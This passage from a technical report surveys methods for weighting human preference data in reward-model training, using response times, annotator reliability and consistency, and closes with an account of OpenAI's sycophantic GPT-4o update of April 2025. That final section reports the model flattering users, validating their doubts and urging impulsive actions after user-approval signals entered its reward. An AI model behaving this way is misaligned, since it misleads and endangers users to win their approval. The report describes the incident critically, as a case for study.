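- 0.964 / 0.482 = 2 for the easy question
- 0.964 / 1.928 = 0.5 for the careful person

Accuracy gives bv = 2 in both cases. Multiplying bv by v/b gives v², which is 4 for the easy question and 1 for the careful person. Taking square roots gives the correct values of v, 2 and 1.

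This calculation assumes that the evidence is equally noisy for everybody, because doubling v, b and the noise together would leave every choice and response time unchanged. It also needs many answers from the same person to the same question, whereas a typical preference dataset has one answer to each question, or a few from different people. Any practical method has to replace the missing repeated answers with an assumption about what different people or questions have in common.

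### One reward for everybody

Sawarni and colleagues make the strongest assumption, that everyone shares the same reward and the same known level of caution. They set this level, b, to 1, so the score difference is the average choice divided by the mean time. A network could learn the mean time for each kind of question, but any error in the learned time would affect the reward. If the learned time is 10% too long, the estimated score difference is about 9% too small.

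Their method reduces this error by starting with a rough reward, r₀, learned from the choices in the usual way. It then fits the final score difference r by minimising the average of

(choice − (actual time − predicted time) × r₀ − predicted time × r)²

The middle term corrects for the difference between the actual and the predicted time. If the rough reward and the predicted time are both 10% too high, the final reward is only about 1% off, because the remaining error is proportional to the product of the two errors.

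For rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the ordinary estimate's error grows exponentially with the size of the reward, while the error of their estimate, which also uses response times, grows much more slowly. This is the same effect as in the comparison of v = 2 with v = 4. When preferences are strong, mistakes are too rare to be informative, but response times still vary.

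In their experiments, the new loss predicted rewards better than ordinary training on choices, both for simple rewards and for neural networks. The most realistic test used Pick-a-Pic, a large public dataset of AI-generated images with people's preferences. However, an existing preference model supplied the "true" reward for each image, and the drift-diffusion process simulated the choices and response times. The experiments therefore show that the method works if people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but they do not test that assumption.

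### The average preference of anonymous annotators

Echenique and colleagues drop the assumption that everybody wants the same thing and give each annotator their own v. The goal is then to estimate the average v across the population. When people differ, choices alone are generally not enough to do this. Dividing the average choice by the mean time no longer works either, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages.

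Their estimator gives each choice a weight that depends on its time:

estimated average preference = average of (choice × w(t))

They look for a function w such that choice × w(t) equals v on average, whatever v is. Because choice and time are independent for a given person and question, and the average choice is tanh(bv), the weights have to average v / tanh(bv). Echenique and colleagues prove that only one smooth function does this. At b = 1, their formula gives the following weights, where one unit of time is the mean time of a person with no preference:

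| Response time | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the choice | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1.01 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

If an undecided person takes ten seconds on average, a choice made after one second counts about 58 times as much as one made after ten. Few methods favour quick judgements so heavily. This one does because people with weak preferences rarely decide that fast, so very quick choices come disproportionately from people with strong preferences.

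The weights depend on the boundary height b, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the shortest times in the data. A high boundary makes very short times rare, so their frequency indicates its height. The researchers prove that, with this estimate, the method converges on the true average preference even if each annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. In their simulations, adding data eventually stopped reducing the error of the ordinary estimate but kept reducing the error of the time-weighted estimate.

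They also tested the method on real choices about money, from a dataset that Amasino and colleagues published in 2019. In it, 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller amount today and a larger amount after a delay of one day to one year. Echenique and colleagues described each person's preferences with two numbers, one for the amount and one for the delay. They fitted these numbers separately for each person and took the average as the target. They then removed the names, drew random samples of up to 5,000 choices, and tried to recover the target.

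The time-weighted estimate was closer to the target at nearly every sample size. With 5,000 choices, its cosine similarity to the target (a measure of how closely two sets of numbers point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1) was about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The angle between the estimate and the target fell from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. This is a real improvement on human data, but the choices-only estimate was already good. The options were also just a few numbers on a screen, which take very little time to read.

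### If some people are more careful than others

The proof assumes that everybody has the same boundary. Echenique and colleagues show that when boundaries differ, the estimate of b falls to the boundary of the least cautious people in the pool as the data grow. They point out that this error is small if everyone's caution lies within a narrow range.

When annotators vary widely in caution, the error can be large. Suppose half the annotators have v = 2 and b = 1, and the other half have v = 1 and b = 2, as in the two cases with equal accuracy. In a large sample the estimated boundary is 1, which is right for the less cautious half, so the method correctly estimates their average preference as 2. The more cautious half take longer, and weights designed for b = 1 treat their slowness as indifference. Calculated numerically from the model, the estimate of their average preference is about 0.14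 instead of 1, which makes the overall estimate 1.07 instead of 1.5.

Estimating preferences from choices alone would give an error of about the same size. Both halves of the annotators are right 98.2% of the time, so a developer who assumes b = 1 would estimate a preference of 2 for everybody, which is too high by 0.5. The time-weighted estimate is too low by 0.43. But weighting by time gives the less cautious half about fourteen times as much influence as the careful half, whereas using choices alone gives them equal influence.

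Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each task or interface if the data record which one each choice came from. The same approach could work for individual annotators who make many choices, but it would lose the method's main attraction, which is that it doesn't require identifying annotators.

Assuming a shared boundary also affects how much each person's preferences count. When two people choose the same answer, the method assigns a weaker preference to the one who took longer, even though some people may take longer over anything that matters to them.

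### Using only the order of the times

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) assume much less, requiring only that quicker choices tend to reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as all of one annotator's comparisons of texts of similar length. Taking twice as long over every comparison wouldn't change the order of an annotator's times, so differences in general speed have no effect.

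Within each group, or a smaller batch of it, the method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to reproduce this ranking by giving faster comparisons a larger gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Every ranking ends with a fixed item whose gap is 0. Since every comparison has to rank above this item, the model also learns to score the chosen answer above the rejected one.

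For a ranking of two comparisons, let d₁ be the score gap between the chosen and the rejected answer in the quicker one, and d₂ the gap in the slower one. The probability of the ranking is

e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1)

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The 1 in each denominator belongs to the fixed item. A group with only one comparison leaves e^(d) / (e^(d) + 1), which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability, so comparisons without a recorded time can go into the same training run.

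This loss contains an implicit weight. At the start of training, when all the gaps are 0, its slope is 0.67 for the quicker comparison and 0.17 for the slower one, so the quicker one begins with four times as much influence. In ordinary training, both slopes would be 0.5.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices and response times. Each training set had only 50 comparisons, split into five groups that differed in general speed. The method needed 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary training to perform equally well, depending on how they simulated the choices.

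| Accuracy on new simulated comparisons | Drift-diffusion choices | Bradley–Terry choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no times | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Times ranked within groups | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Times ranked across all groups | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| Times shuffled at random | 67.2% | 67.3% |

Ranking the times across all five groups was worse than ignoring them, because a fast group's weak preferences then ranked above a slow group's strong ones. The improvement was much smaller when the choices came from the drift-diffusion model, whose times were noisier. Misleading times made results five to ten points worse in these tests, and good ones improved them by at most four, so a developer would want evidence that the times are informative before using them.

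### Real response times on chatbot answers

MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, allows a more realistic test because it does record how long annotators took. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers, and four annotators from a pool of 227 judged each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on one randomly chosen judgement per pair. They compared several signals of preference strength, repeated each test 30 times, and measured performance on RewardBench 2.

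| Signal used to rank the comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Annotator's statement that the preference was slight or clear | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than random numbers, and both made the reward model considerably worse than ordinary training. Annotators' own ratings of preference strength raised the score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among annotators raised it by 3 points, which shows that the ranking method can improve a reward model for language if the signal is good enough.

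Agreement, however, costs much more to measure than response time. With agreement, the method matched ordinary training using about 30% fewer pairs, but measuring it took four judgements per pair, so the total number of judgements was about 2.8 times as high. Kaufmann and colleagues use agreement as a proof of concept rather than as a way to save money.

They suggest that the times failed because MultiPref's annotators did more than choose an answer. The annotators also rated the strength of their preference, compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons. The recorded time covers all of this work, so it might be long even when an annotator formed a clear preference in two seconds.

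The correlations support this explanation. The researchers used agreement among annotators as a proxy for the true strength of a preference. The typical correlation between an annotator's response times and agreement was −0.08, so quicker choices went with more agreement, as expected, but only very weakly. The correlation between response time and text length was 0.47. Among texts of similar length, the correlation between response time and agreement shrank to −0.05.

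When the data weren't grouped by annotator, response times did worse than random order at predicting MultiPref's own held-out judgements. One explanation Kaufmann and colleagues propose is that habitually fast annotators give poor labels, which the method wrongly treats as strong preferences. They don't test this directly, but the drift-diffusion model would predict it for annotators with a low b.

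### Reading, distraction and careless clicks

Even without MultiPref's extra questions, reading time would make response times hard to interpret when annotators compare language model answers. Suppose an annotator needs between 40 and 120 seconds to read two answers, depending on their length, and then between 2 and 10 seconds to choose. Reading time then varies ten times as much as choosing time, which is the part that carries information about preference.

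Psychologists handle this by adding a "non-decision time" to the model. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat it as constant for images, but that for language it may depend on the text. Even a constant delay is a serious problem for Echenique and colleagues' estimator, because it eliminates the shortest times and so makes the standard estimate of b grow without limit as the data grow. Their corrected version estimates the delay and subtracts it, but this works only if the delay is the same for every person and every pair.

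For long chatbot answers, they suggest treating reading difficulty as one more feature that contributes to v. This seems unlikely to be enough, because an extra feature in their linear model pushes v towards one of the two answers and so would represent a preference for that answer. But a long pair takes more time to read whichever answer the person chooses.

Distraction does less harm. If somebody fetches a coffee halfway through a comparison, the long response time makes them look nearly indifferent. Echenique and colleagues' estimator then gives their choice almost no weight, and ResponseRank puts it near the bottom of the ranking, so the developer loses most of one good judgement. Very long times have more influence in Sawarni and colleagues' method, because its loss function uses the time directly. For their guarantees on small samples, they limit how much any single time can contribute.

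Careless clicks are more dangerous because these methods treat them as strong preferences. Suppose 5% of annotators click on whichever answer appears first, after a time of 0.1, and b stays at 1. Each of those clicks has a weight of 9, so together they contribute 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 to the estimated average preference in favour of the first answer. If the true average among everyone else is 0.25 in favour of the other answer, the estimate becomes about 0.21 in favour of the first. In ordinary training, 5% of the judgements could reverse the result only if the rest were almost evenly split.

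The clicks would also lower the estimate of b, because it depends on the shortest times. If the estimate fell from 1 to 0.5, a click at 0.1 would have a weight of 3 and an honest choice at 0.5 a weight of about 0.008. The click would then count nearly 400 times as much as the honest choice, up from nine times.

A developer can discard choices made too quickly for anyone to have read the answers, though these are easier to identify when the answers are a page of text than when they are two images. This doesn't catch an annotator who waits a plausible time and then clicks at random. Mixing in some comparisons with an obvious right answer would help, because an annotator who answers those quickly and correctly probably finds them easy, while one who answers quickly but wrongly probably isn't reading.

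These precautions are impossible with most existing data. Echenique and colleagues say that standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times. MultiPref does, but its times include work other than making the choice. They argue that developers should start recording response times, since doing so costs almost nothing and doesn't require knowing who the annotator is. Recording them is sensible, but the MultiPref result is a good reason not to train on them yet.

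Response times would be more useful if they excluded reading time. An interface could show the two answers, start the clock when the annotator presses a key to signal that they have finished reading, and record the choice before asking for reasons or ratings. People often form a preference while they read, so the measured time would still leave out some of the decision, though less of it when the answers are short. Kaufmann and colleagues also expect response times to be more informative when annotators only make a simple choice between two options.

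## Weighting or removing inconsistent annotators

A careless click is hard to recognise from its timing, so a developer may want a more direct estimate of how reliable each annotator is. They could then give reliable annotators more weight or remove unreliable ones. If a question has a right answer and annotators make mistakes independently, a classical formula gives the best weights.

Suppose several people vote on which of two answers is correct. Each voter is right with probability p, whichever answer is correct, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. The most accurate rule adds up the votes for each answer, giving each vote

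weight = log(p / (1 − p))

where log is the natural logarithm. A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. If one 90% voter chooses A and four 60% voters choose B, the totals are 2.20 and 1.62, so the one outvotes the four.

The formula comes from multiplying odds. A 90% voter is nine times as likely to choose A when A is correct as when B is, and a 60% voter is 1.5 times as likely to choose B when B is correct as when A is. With one 90% voter choosing A and four 60% voters choosing B, the odds on A are 9 / 1.5⁴, or about 1.8 to 1, which is a probability of 64%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and produces the weights.

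A simple majority of these five voters would be right 79% of the time, while the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. The weaker voters would need six votes, all on the same side, to overrule the strong one. Somebody who is right half the time gets a weight of 0, and somebody who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, which means that their vote counts for the other answer. (For a pair of outputs with a given score gap, an annotator's weight is proportional to their β.)

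Like inverse-variance weighting, the formula fails if voters share their mistakes.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The formula requires each voter's accuracy, but developers collect votes because they don't have the right answers to check them against. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates both the right answers and each voter's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone.

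Three annotators are enough to show how this is possible. If two people make independent mistakes on two-way questions, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

Suppose X agrees with Y on 58% of the questions and with Z on 58%, while Y and Z agree with each other on only 52%. This gives three equations with three unknowns. If all three do better than chance, the only solution is that X is right 90% of the time and Y and Z are each right 60% of the time. X's estimated accuracy is higher because Y and Z each agree with X more often than with each other.

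The full method also handles many annotators, missing answers and people who make one kind of mistake more than another. Huang and colleagues apply it to comparisons with three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It alternates between two calculations:

1. Given the current estimate of each annotator's error rates, calculate the probability of each possible right label for every comparison.
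2. Given those probabilities, recalculate how often each annotator chose each label when A was better, when B was better and when the two were tied.

The process can start from the majority's choices and stops when the estimates stop changing. Each round makes the observed labels more probable under the model, but the final solution may not be the best one overall. With only two labels and equal error rates in both directions, the first calculation reduces to a vote in which each annotator has weight log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy.

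Simpler reliability weights may not help much. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated annotators who sorted products for price statistics. Weighting each vote in proportion to a reliability score barely improved on a simple majority, while Dawid and Skene's method recovered the right labels much better. This may be partly because such weights are too similar. If the five voters' weights were their accuracies, the strong voter would have 0.9 and the other four would have 2.4 between them, so the four would outvote the strong one. The simulation also suited Dawid and Skene's method, because every product had a right category.

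### How often people contradict themselves

A developer can also compare each person's scores with that person's other scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position* with two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a small language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

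| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 19.9% | 35.7% |
| Typical (median) annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These rates are uncertain. In a robustness check with 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% were inconsistent. Many of the inconsistent pairs may also reflect reasonable judgements. Only 65 of the 136 in PRISM involved exactly the same response, and an annotator can reasonably give different scores to two different responses to the same prompt.

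The 673 PluriHarms observations came from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of the pairs, the two prompts differed in ways that should affect the rating. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other what personal details it records. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

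The best evidence is 44 PRISM cases in which a model gave the same response to the same prompt more than once, and the same person's scores for it differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points. One person rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 in turn. Another rated an accurate answer about burying a geocache at 89 and then at 15.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by probable cause, because different causes call for different remedies:

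- They classified 25 as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers by people who have no opinion. The "Hello" ratings are an example, and the suggested remedy is to exclude such ratings or give them less weight.
- In 14 cases, people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, depending on what came to mind. One person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could look balanced or evasive. The remedy is to ask a more specific question.
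- Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task. For example, one person gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt.
- One looked like a real but unsettled opinion, which should stay in the training data.

This classification relies heavily on the researchers' judgement. The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and they regard this as support for their categories. But one of their criteria was whether people could plausibly have a preference about the content, so the result partly follows from the criteria.

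Judging whether two prompts are equivalent is also difficult. One PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. PluriHarms treats the requests as identical, but their average ratings were 80 and 65, so the annotators as a group may have seen a difference.

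### Inconsistency and milder harm ratings

Annotators' inconsistency may reflect more than noise. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent annotators tend to give milder harm ratings, so removing them makes the average rating more severe.

They used a different measure for this analysis. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme, the researchers then calculated

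inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance of a random selection of that person's ratings

A ratio near 0 means that the annotator rates everything in a theme alike. A ratio of 1 means that their ratings vary as much within a theme as in a random selection of prompts. The correlation between annotators' ratios and their average harm ratings was −0.65. The half of the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. (Removing the milder half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.)

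The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the high-inconsistency annotators, which meant removing half of all annotators in the simulation they describe, flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Compared with drawing panels from everybody, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11, so restricting the pool changes many verdicts even when it keeps the supposedly worse annotators.

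A perfectly consistent annotator can also have a high inconsistency ratio. Suppose five of ten prompts are about weapons, and three of those ask for dangerous instructions while the other two ask about history. One annotator rates all five weapons prompts 90 and everything else 10, which gives a ratio of 0 for the weapons theme. A second annotator rates only the three dangerous requests 90 and everything else 10. Their ratio is about 1.3, which would count as worse than random on the researchers' scale, even though they followed a clear rule and arguably made the better judgement.

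Anyone who regards a whole theme as harmful gets both a low ratio and a high average, so the link between inconsistency and mildness may come partly from the measure itself. Having annotators rate the same prompt twice would be a fairer test, but PluriHarms annotators never did this.

Another result suggests that weighting annotators may be the wrong correction anyway. In a statistical model of the ratio, the annotator accounted for about 11% of the variation attributed to annotators, themes or chance, while the theme accounted for about half. One reliability weight per person can't correct for people being inconsistent about some themes and consistent about others.

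Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by these measures improves a reward model. They also respond to several objections.

One objection is that existing noise models could handle the problem by estimating each annotator's error rates. The reply is that such models don't distinguish someone with no opinion from someone whose opinion depends on the wording, and that a standard noise model is poorly suited to errors that mostly make ratings too mild. The first point is good, but the second is weaker against Dawid and Skene's method, which can estimate separately how often someone calls a harmful prompt harmless and how often they do the reverse.

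A more practical objection is that current training works well enough because errors average out. Systematic errors don't average out, but the 13-point gap shows only that the two halves of the pool disagree. Without a true harm rating to compare them with, it doesn't show that the milder half is wrong.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against attributing inconsistency to inattention, which would call for better screening of annotators. They say the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the content and wording. To limit the cost of checking consistency, they suggest that a developer could repeat only 5% to 8% of each person's items. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They acknowledge that it is still unknown how widespread the problem is in other datasets and how it affects finished models.

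### Weighting the training loss by reliability

Huang and colleagues tested whether reliability estimates improve a trained model, but they trained the policy directly on comparisons instead of building a separate reward model. They used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which has 11,824 pairs with up to six judgements each.

Their method uses the reliability estimates twice. It first replaces each pair's majority label with the most probable label under Dawid and Skene's method, and drops the pair if that label is a tie. It then sets the pair's loss weight from the estimates, and this weight rises with agreement.

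To calculate this weight, each annotator gets a reliability score, which is their estimated chance of giving the right label, averaged over the three possible right labels. Random guessing would score about 0.33, and the average in MultiPref was 0.65. The researchers divide the votes for A and B in proportion to these scores and calculate the entropy of the result, a measure of disagreement that runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. Then

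loss weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(1 − entropy))

For four equally reliable annotators, the weight is 0.88 for a unanimous vote, 0.59 for a 3–1 vote and 0.50 for an even split. The formula measures how far the annotators agree with each other, even when most of them disagree with the label used for training. If one annotator with a score of 0.9 overrules four with scores of 0.6, the pair gets a weight of 0.58, the same as if the label had followed the four.

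The researchers added their method to three existing ways of training on comparisons, including Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and applied each to two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two automatic benchmarks that measure how often a model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. The new method did better than ordinary training in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant.

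Reliability weighting produced the largest gains with a training method called SimPO. Ordinary SimPO training on HelpSteer2 reduced Llama-3's win rate on Arena-Hard from 36.9% to 6.1%. With reliability weighting, the win rate was 26.1%, still well below the original.

The researchers also tested the two parts separately by training Llama-3 on MultiPref with DPO. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for the benchmark's bias toward long answers.

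| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Loss weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the estimated labels. The loss weights barely improved the score on their own and added about one point when combined with them. When the researchers used a harsher weight, which fell to 0 for an evenly split pair, the AlpacaEval score dropped back to 35.5%.

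The estimated labels also raised the share of pairs labelled as ties from 12% to 29%, which cut the training data by 19%, from 9,177 pairs to 7,424. This cut probably explains why training took 19% less time, which Huang and colleagues attribute to cleaner and better-weighted data.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from knowing who is reliable and how much from discarding disputed pairs. In one test, the researchers dropped judgements whose annotators had said they were unsure. This improved results less than the full method did, but it removed only 4% of the judgements. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everybody listed first for a pair as one person, everybody listed second as another, and so on. The method still helped. They argue that these positions differ systematically, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that dropping disputed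 pairs helps.

Differences of one or two points may not mean much in these tests. Changing a setting that controls how steeply the loss weight rises made the Arena-Hard score vary between 44.3% and 46.6% with no clear pattern, and the researchers list only one random seed. The reliability scores also contain errors. Scores below 0.4 mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs, so the method would give newcomers low scores for lack of data, as if they were poor judges.

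### Consistent people in a minority

The main objection to measuring reliability by agreement is that a different taste looks like an error, which was also the objection to comparing two groups' β. Suppose 70% of annotators like blunt answers, 30% like gentle ones, and nobody misjudges their own taste. In half of the pairs, one answer is plainly better and everybody picks it. In the other half, one answer is blunt and the other gentle.

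Dawid and Skene's method estimates one right label for each pair, and the best-fitting labels here are the majority's. People who like blunt answers then appear to be right every time, and people who like gentle answers only half the time. The log(p / (1 − p)) formula gives the second group a weight of 0, the same as it would give someone tossing a coin.

With five randomly chosen annotators per pair and a simple majority vote, gentle answers would win about 16% of the disputed pairs. With the estimated weights, they would almost never win. The weighting would affect a reward model even more. If the model trained on every individual vote, the 70–30 split would imply a score gap of 0.85 in favour of blunt answers. If it trained on the weighted labels, blunt answers would win nearly all the disputed pairs, and very little would limit the size of the gap.

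Estimating each annotator's error rates in more detail doesn't solve this. Those rates describe how often someone says A when the right label is B, but the answers are usually labelled A and B arbitrarily. A consistent preference for gentle answers therefore produces errors in both directions and looks like random error.

Huang and colleagues write that their estimated preference only combines conflicting judgements into one signal and isn't meant to impose a single correct answer. But their calculation counts every departure from that signal as unreliability. Their benchmarks measure one overall win rate, so they couldn't have revealed harm to a minority.

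Comparing people with themselves avoids this particular problem. Suppose somebody has a settled view on each pair and reports it correctly with probability p, independently each time. Then the share of repeated comparisons on which they give the same answer satisfies

2 × (self-agreement rate) − 1 = (2p − 1)²

An annotator who repeats their answer 80% of the time has a p of about 89% and a weight of 2.06. For one who repeats it 58% of the time, p is 70% and the weight is 0.85. Annotators who reliably choose gentle answers get as much weight as those who reliably choose blunt ones.

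Measuring an annotator's consistency takes more repeated items than a developer might expect. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per annotator. With 20, someone whose true rate of repeating their answers is 80% could easily score anywhere from about 62% to 98%, so the check can identify people who answer almost at random but can't rank the rest. People who remember their first answers will also look more consistent than they are.

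A self-consistency check can't detect bias, so an annotator who always picks the longer answer will pass it. Two annotators can also both pass while disagreeing with each other because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out.

They checked whether filtering by their inconsistency ratio would remove particular kinds of people. Age, education, politics, race and other traits explained little of the variation. This is mildly reassuring, but the main analysis had only 97 annotators. The filter would also still have favoured people who rate prompts as more harmful, so a filter like this can remove a point of view without removing a demographic group.

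### Evidence or authority

Whether a minority's votes should count as errors depends on why the developer is asking people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they have special knowledge.

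These roles have different consequences for expert weights and for people who disagree:

| Role of annotators | Who should count for more | People who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Those who best predict the designers' verdicts | Remove them if they diverge too often |
| Evidence about a fact | Those who know the subject | Probably mistaken, so agreement is a useful check |
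| Evidence about a community's views | Nobody for knowing the subject, though groups may need reweighting to match the population | Keep them, because their numbers are part of the answer |
| Authority | Nobody for knowing the subject, though fairness may justify extra weight for a minority group | Keep them, because removing them undermines the authority |

The log(p / (1 − p)) formula belongs in the row on evidence about a fact. Expertise can also matter for evidence about a community, but only expertise in predicting people. A moderator with ten years' experience may know better than any one user what users find offensive.

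Coyne finds that developers often mix these roles. OpenAI's InstructGPT team wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and when choosing annotators they used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off. This screening makes sense if annotators only extend the designers' judgement, but it would defeat the aim of learning community standards, because it would remove the people who could show that the designers' views differed from the community's. Coyne also warns that a company might present its annotators as independent while still overruling them, so that it appears to share responsibility it has kept.

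The most contestable idea is that annotators have authority, and Coyne considers three objections to it. The first is that "authority" is too grand a word for people clicking on a screen. Coyne replies that the word means only the ability to give someone a reason to act that doesn't depend on superior knowledge.

Another objection is that annotators usually answer questions about whether something is harmful or helpful, which sounds like giving evidence. Coyne answers that many of these questions are so open-ended that answering them amounts to making a decision, especially when annotators are just asked which output they prefer. This is plausible for matters of taste, but less convincing when an annotator is trying to report a fact and doesn't know that anyone will treat the answer as a decision.

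The objection about power is harder to answer. Designers choose the questions, pay the annotators and decide how to combine their answers, so it is hard to see how annotators could have authority over designers. Coyne compares designers to governments, which create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. But an agency usually has legal protection, while a developer can end an annotation contract or discard the results without telling anyone.

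Coyne also requires that the annotators be a random or representative sample of the population and that the developer consent to being bound by them. A pool that a vendor recruited for speed and price doesn't meet these conditions, so a developer who uses one can't defend equal weights by saying that the annotators represent the public.

Even where annotators have authority, the developer can remove some ratings. Nobody loses their vote in an election for changing their mind, so it would be wrong to exclude people just because their judgements vary. But the person who rated the reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 probably had no view to express, so discarding those ratings doesn't silence anyone. Dropping questions on which people have no opinion makes more sense here than dropping people. It also fits the finding that inconsistency depends more on the theme than on the annotator.

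### Giving experts more weight on some questions only

Coyne recommends splitting an overall judgement into separate questions and deciding the annotators' role for each one. Whether a medication dose is correct is a question of fact, so expert judgements should count for more. Whether quoting an offensive word from a song is acceptable depends on community standards, so the developer needs a representative sample. Coyne gives the company the main say over the chatbot's general tone, because it has an interest in how its product sounds.

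It isn't always obvious whether a question should go to experts or to a representative group. One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The result is a fact, but Coyne would let a representative group decide whether the chatbot should refuse, because that decision raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Somebody who thinks a chatbot should always state well-established facts would leave the decision to experts. The choice of group can therefore determine the outcome.

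Asking separate questions also lets the developer give experts more weight only on the matters they know better. Suppose one pharmacist and four patients compare two answers about a painkiller. The pharmacist's judgement should count for more on which dose is correct, but the patients may well be better judges of which answer is easier to understand. If each person gives only an overall preference, the developer has to use the same weight for both matters, which is bound to be wrong for one of them.

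The developer still has to combine the results when the answer with the correct dose is also the harder one to understand. Coyne acknowledges that splitting the questions does not solve this problem. The weights can be chosen by the designers, people with relevant evidence, or a representative group. For a painkiller, a developer could study which kind of answer leads to fewer patients taking the wrong dose. No such study would settle how to weigh humour against politeness, so the developer would have to say whose preference decides.

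## Thumbs and hearts from users as training signals at OpenAI and Meta

A chatbot's users judge answers to their own questions for free, by pressing a thumbs-up or a heart, carrying on the conversation or leaving. Annotators judge answers to other people's questions, follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and may not share users' priorities. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that users are therefore the better guide to what users want. Users also bring real tasks in numbers no vendor could supply, which gives their signals a large weight by default.

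OpenAI and Meta have both described what happened when they put such signals into the reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

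OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update changed the use of user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs signal probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

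In this early assessment, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to the combination of changes. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither of its two posts about the update gives the weight of any signal or reports a test of the update without the thumbs, so other developers can't use the case to determine how much weight on thumbs is too much.

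It does illustrate how a developer can weaken a signal without changing its weight. Suppose the primary signal is the only one and has a weight of 1. If the developer adds a second signal with a weight of 0.5, the primary signal's share of the total weight falls to two-thirds.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before a release: automated evaluations of skills such as maths, coding and chat; safety evaluations; hands-on testing by experienced staff; and an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new model and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide releases measured sycophancy. The users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model.

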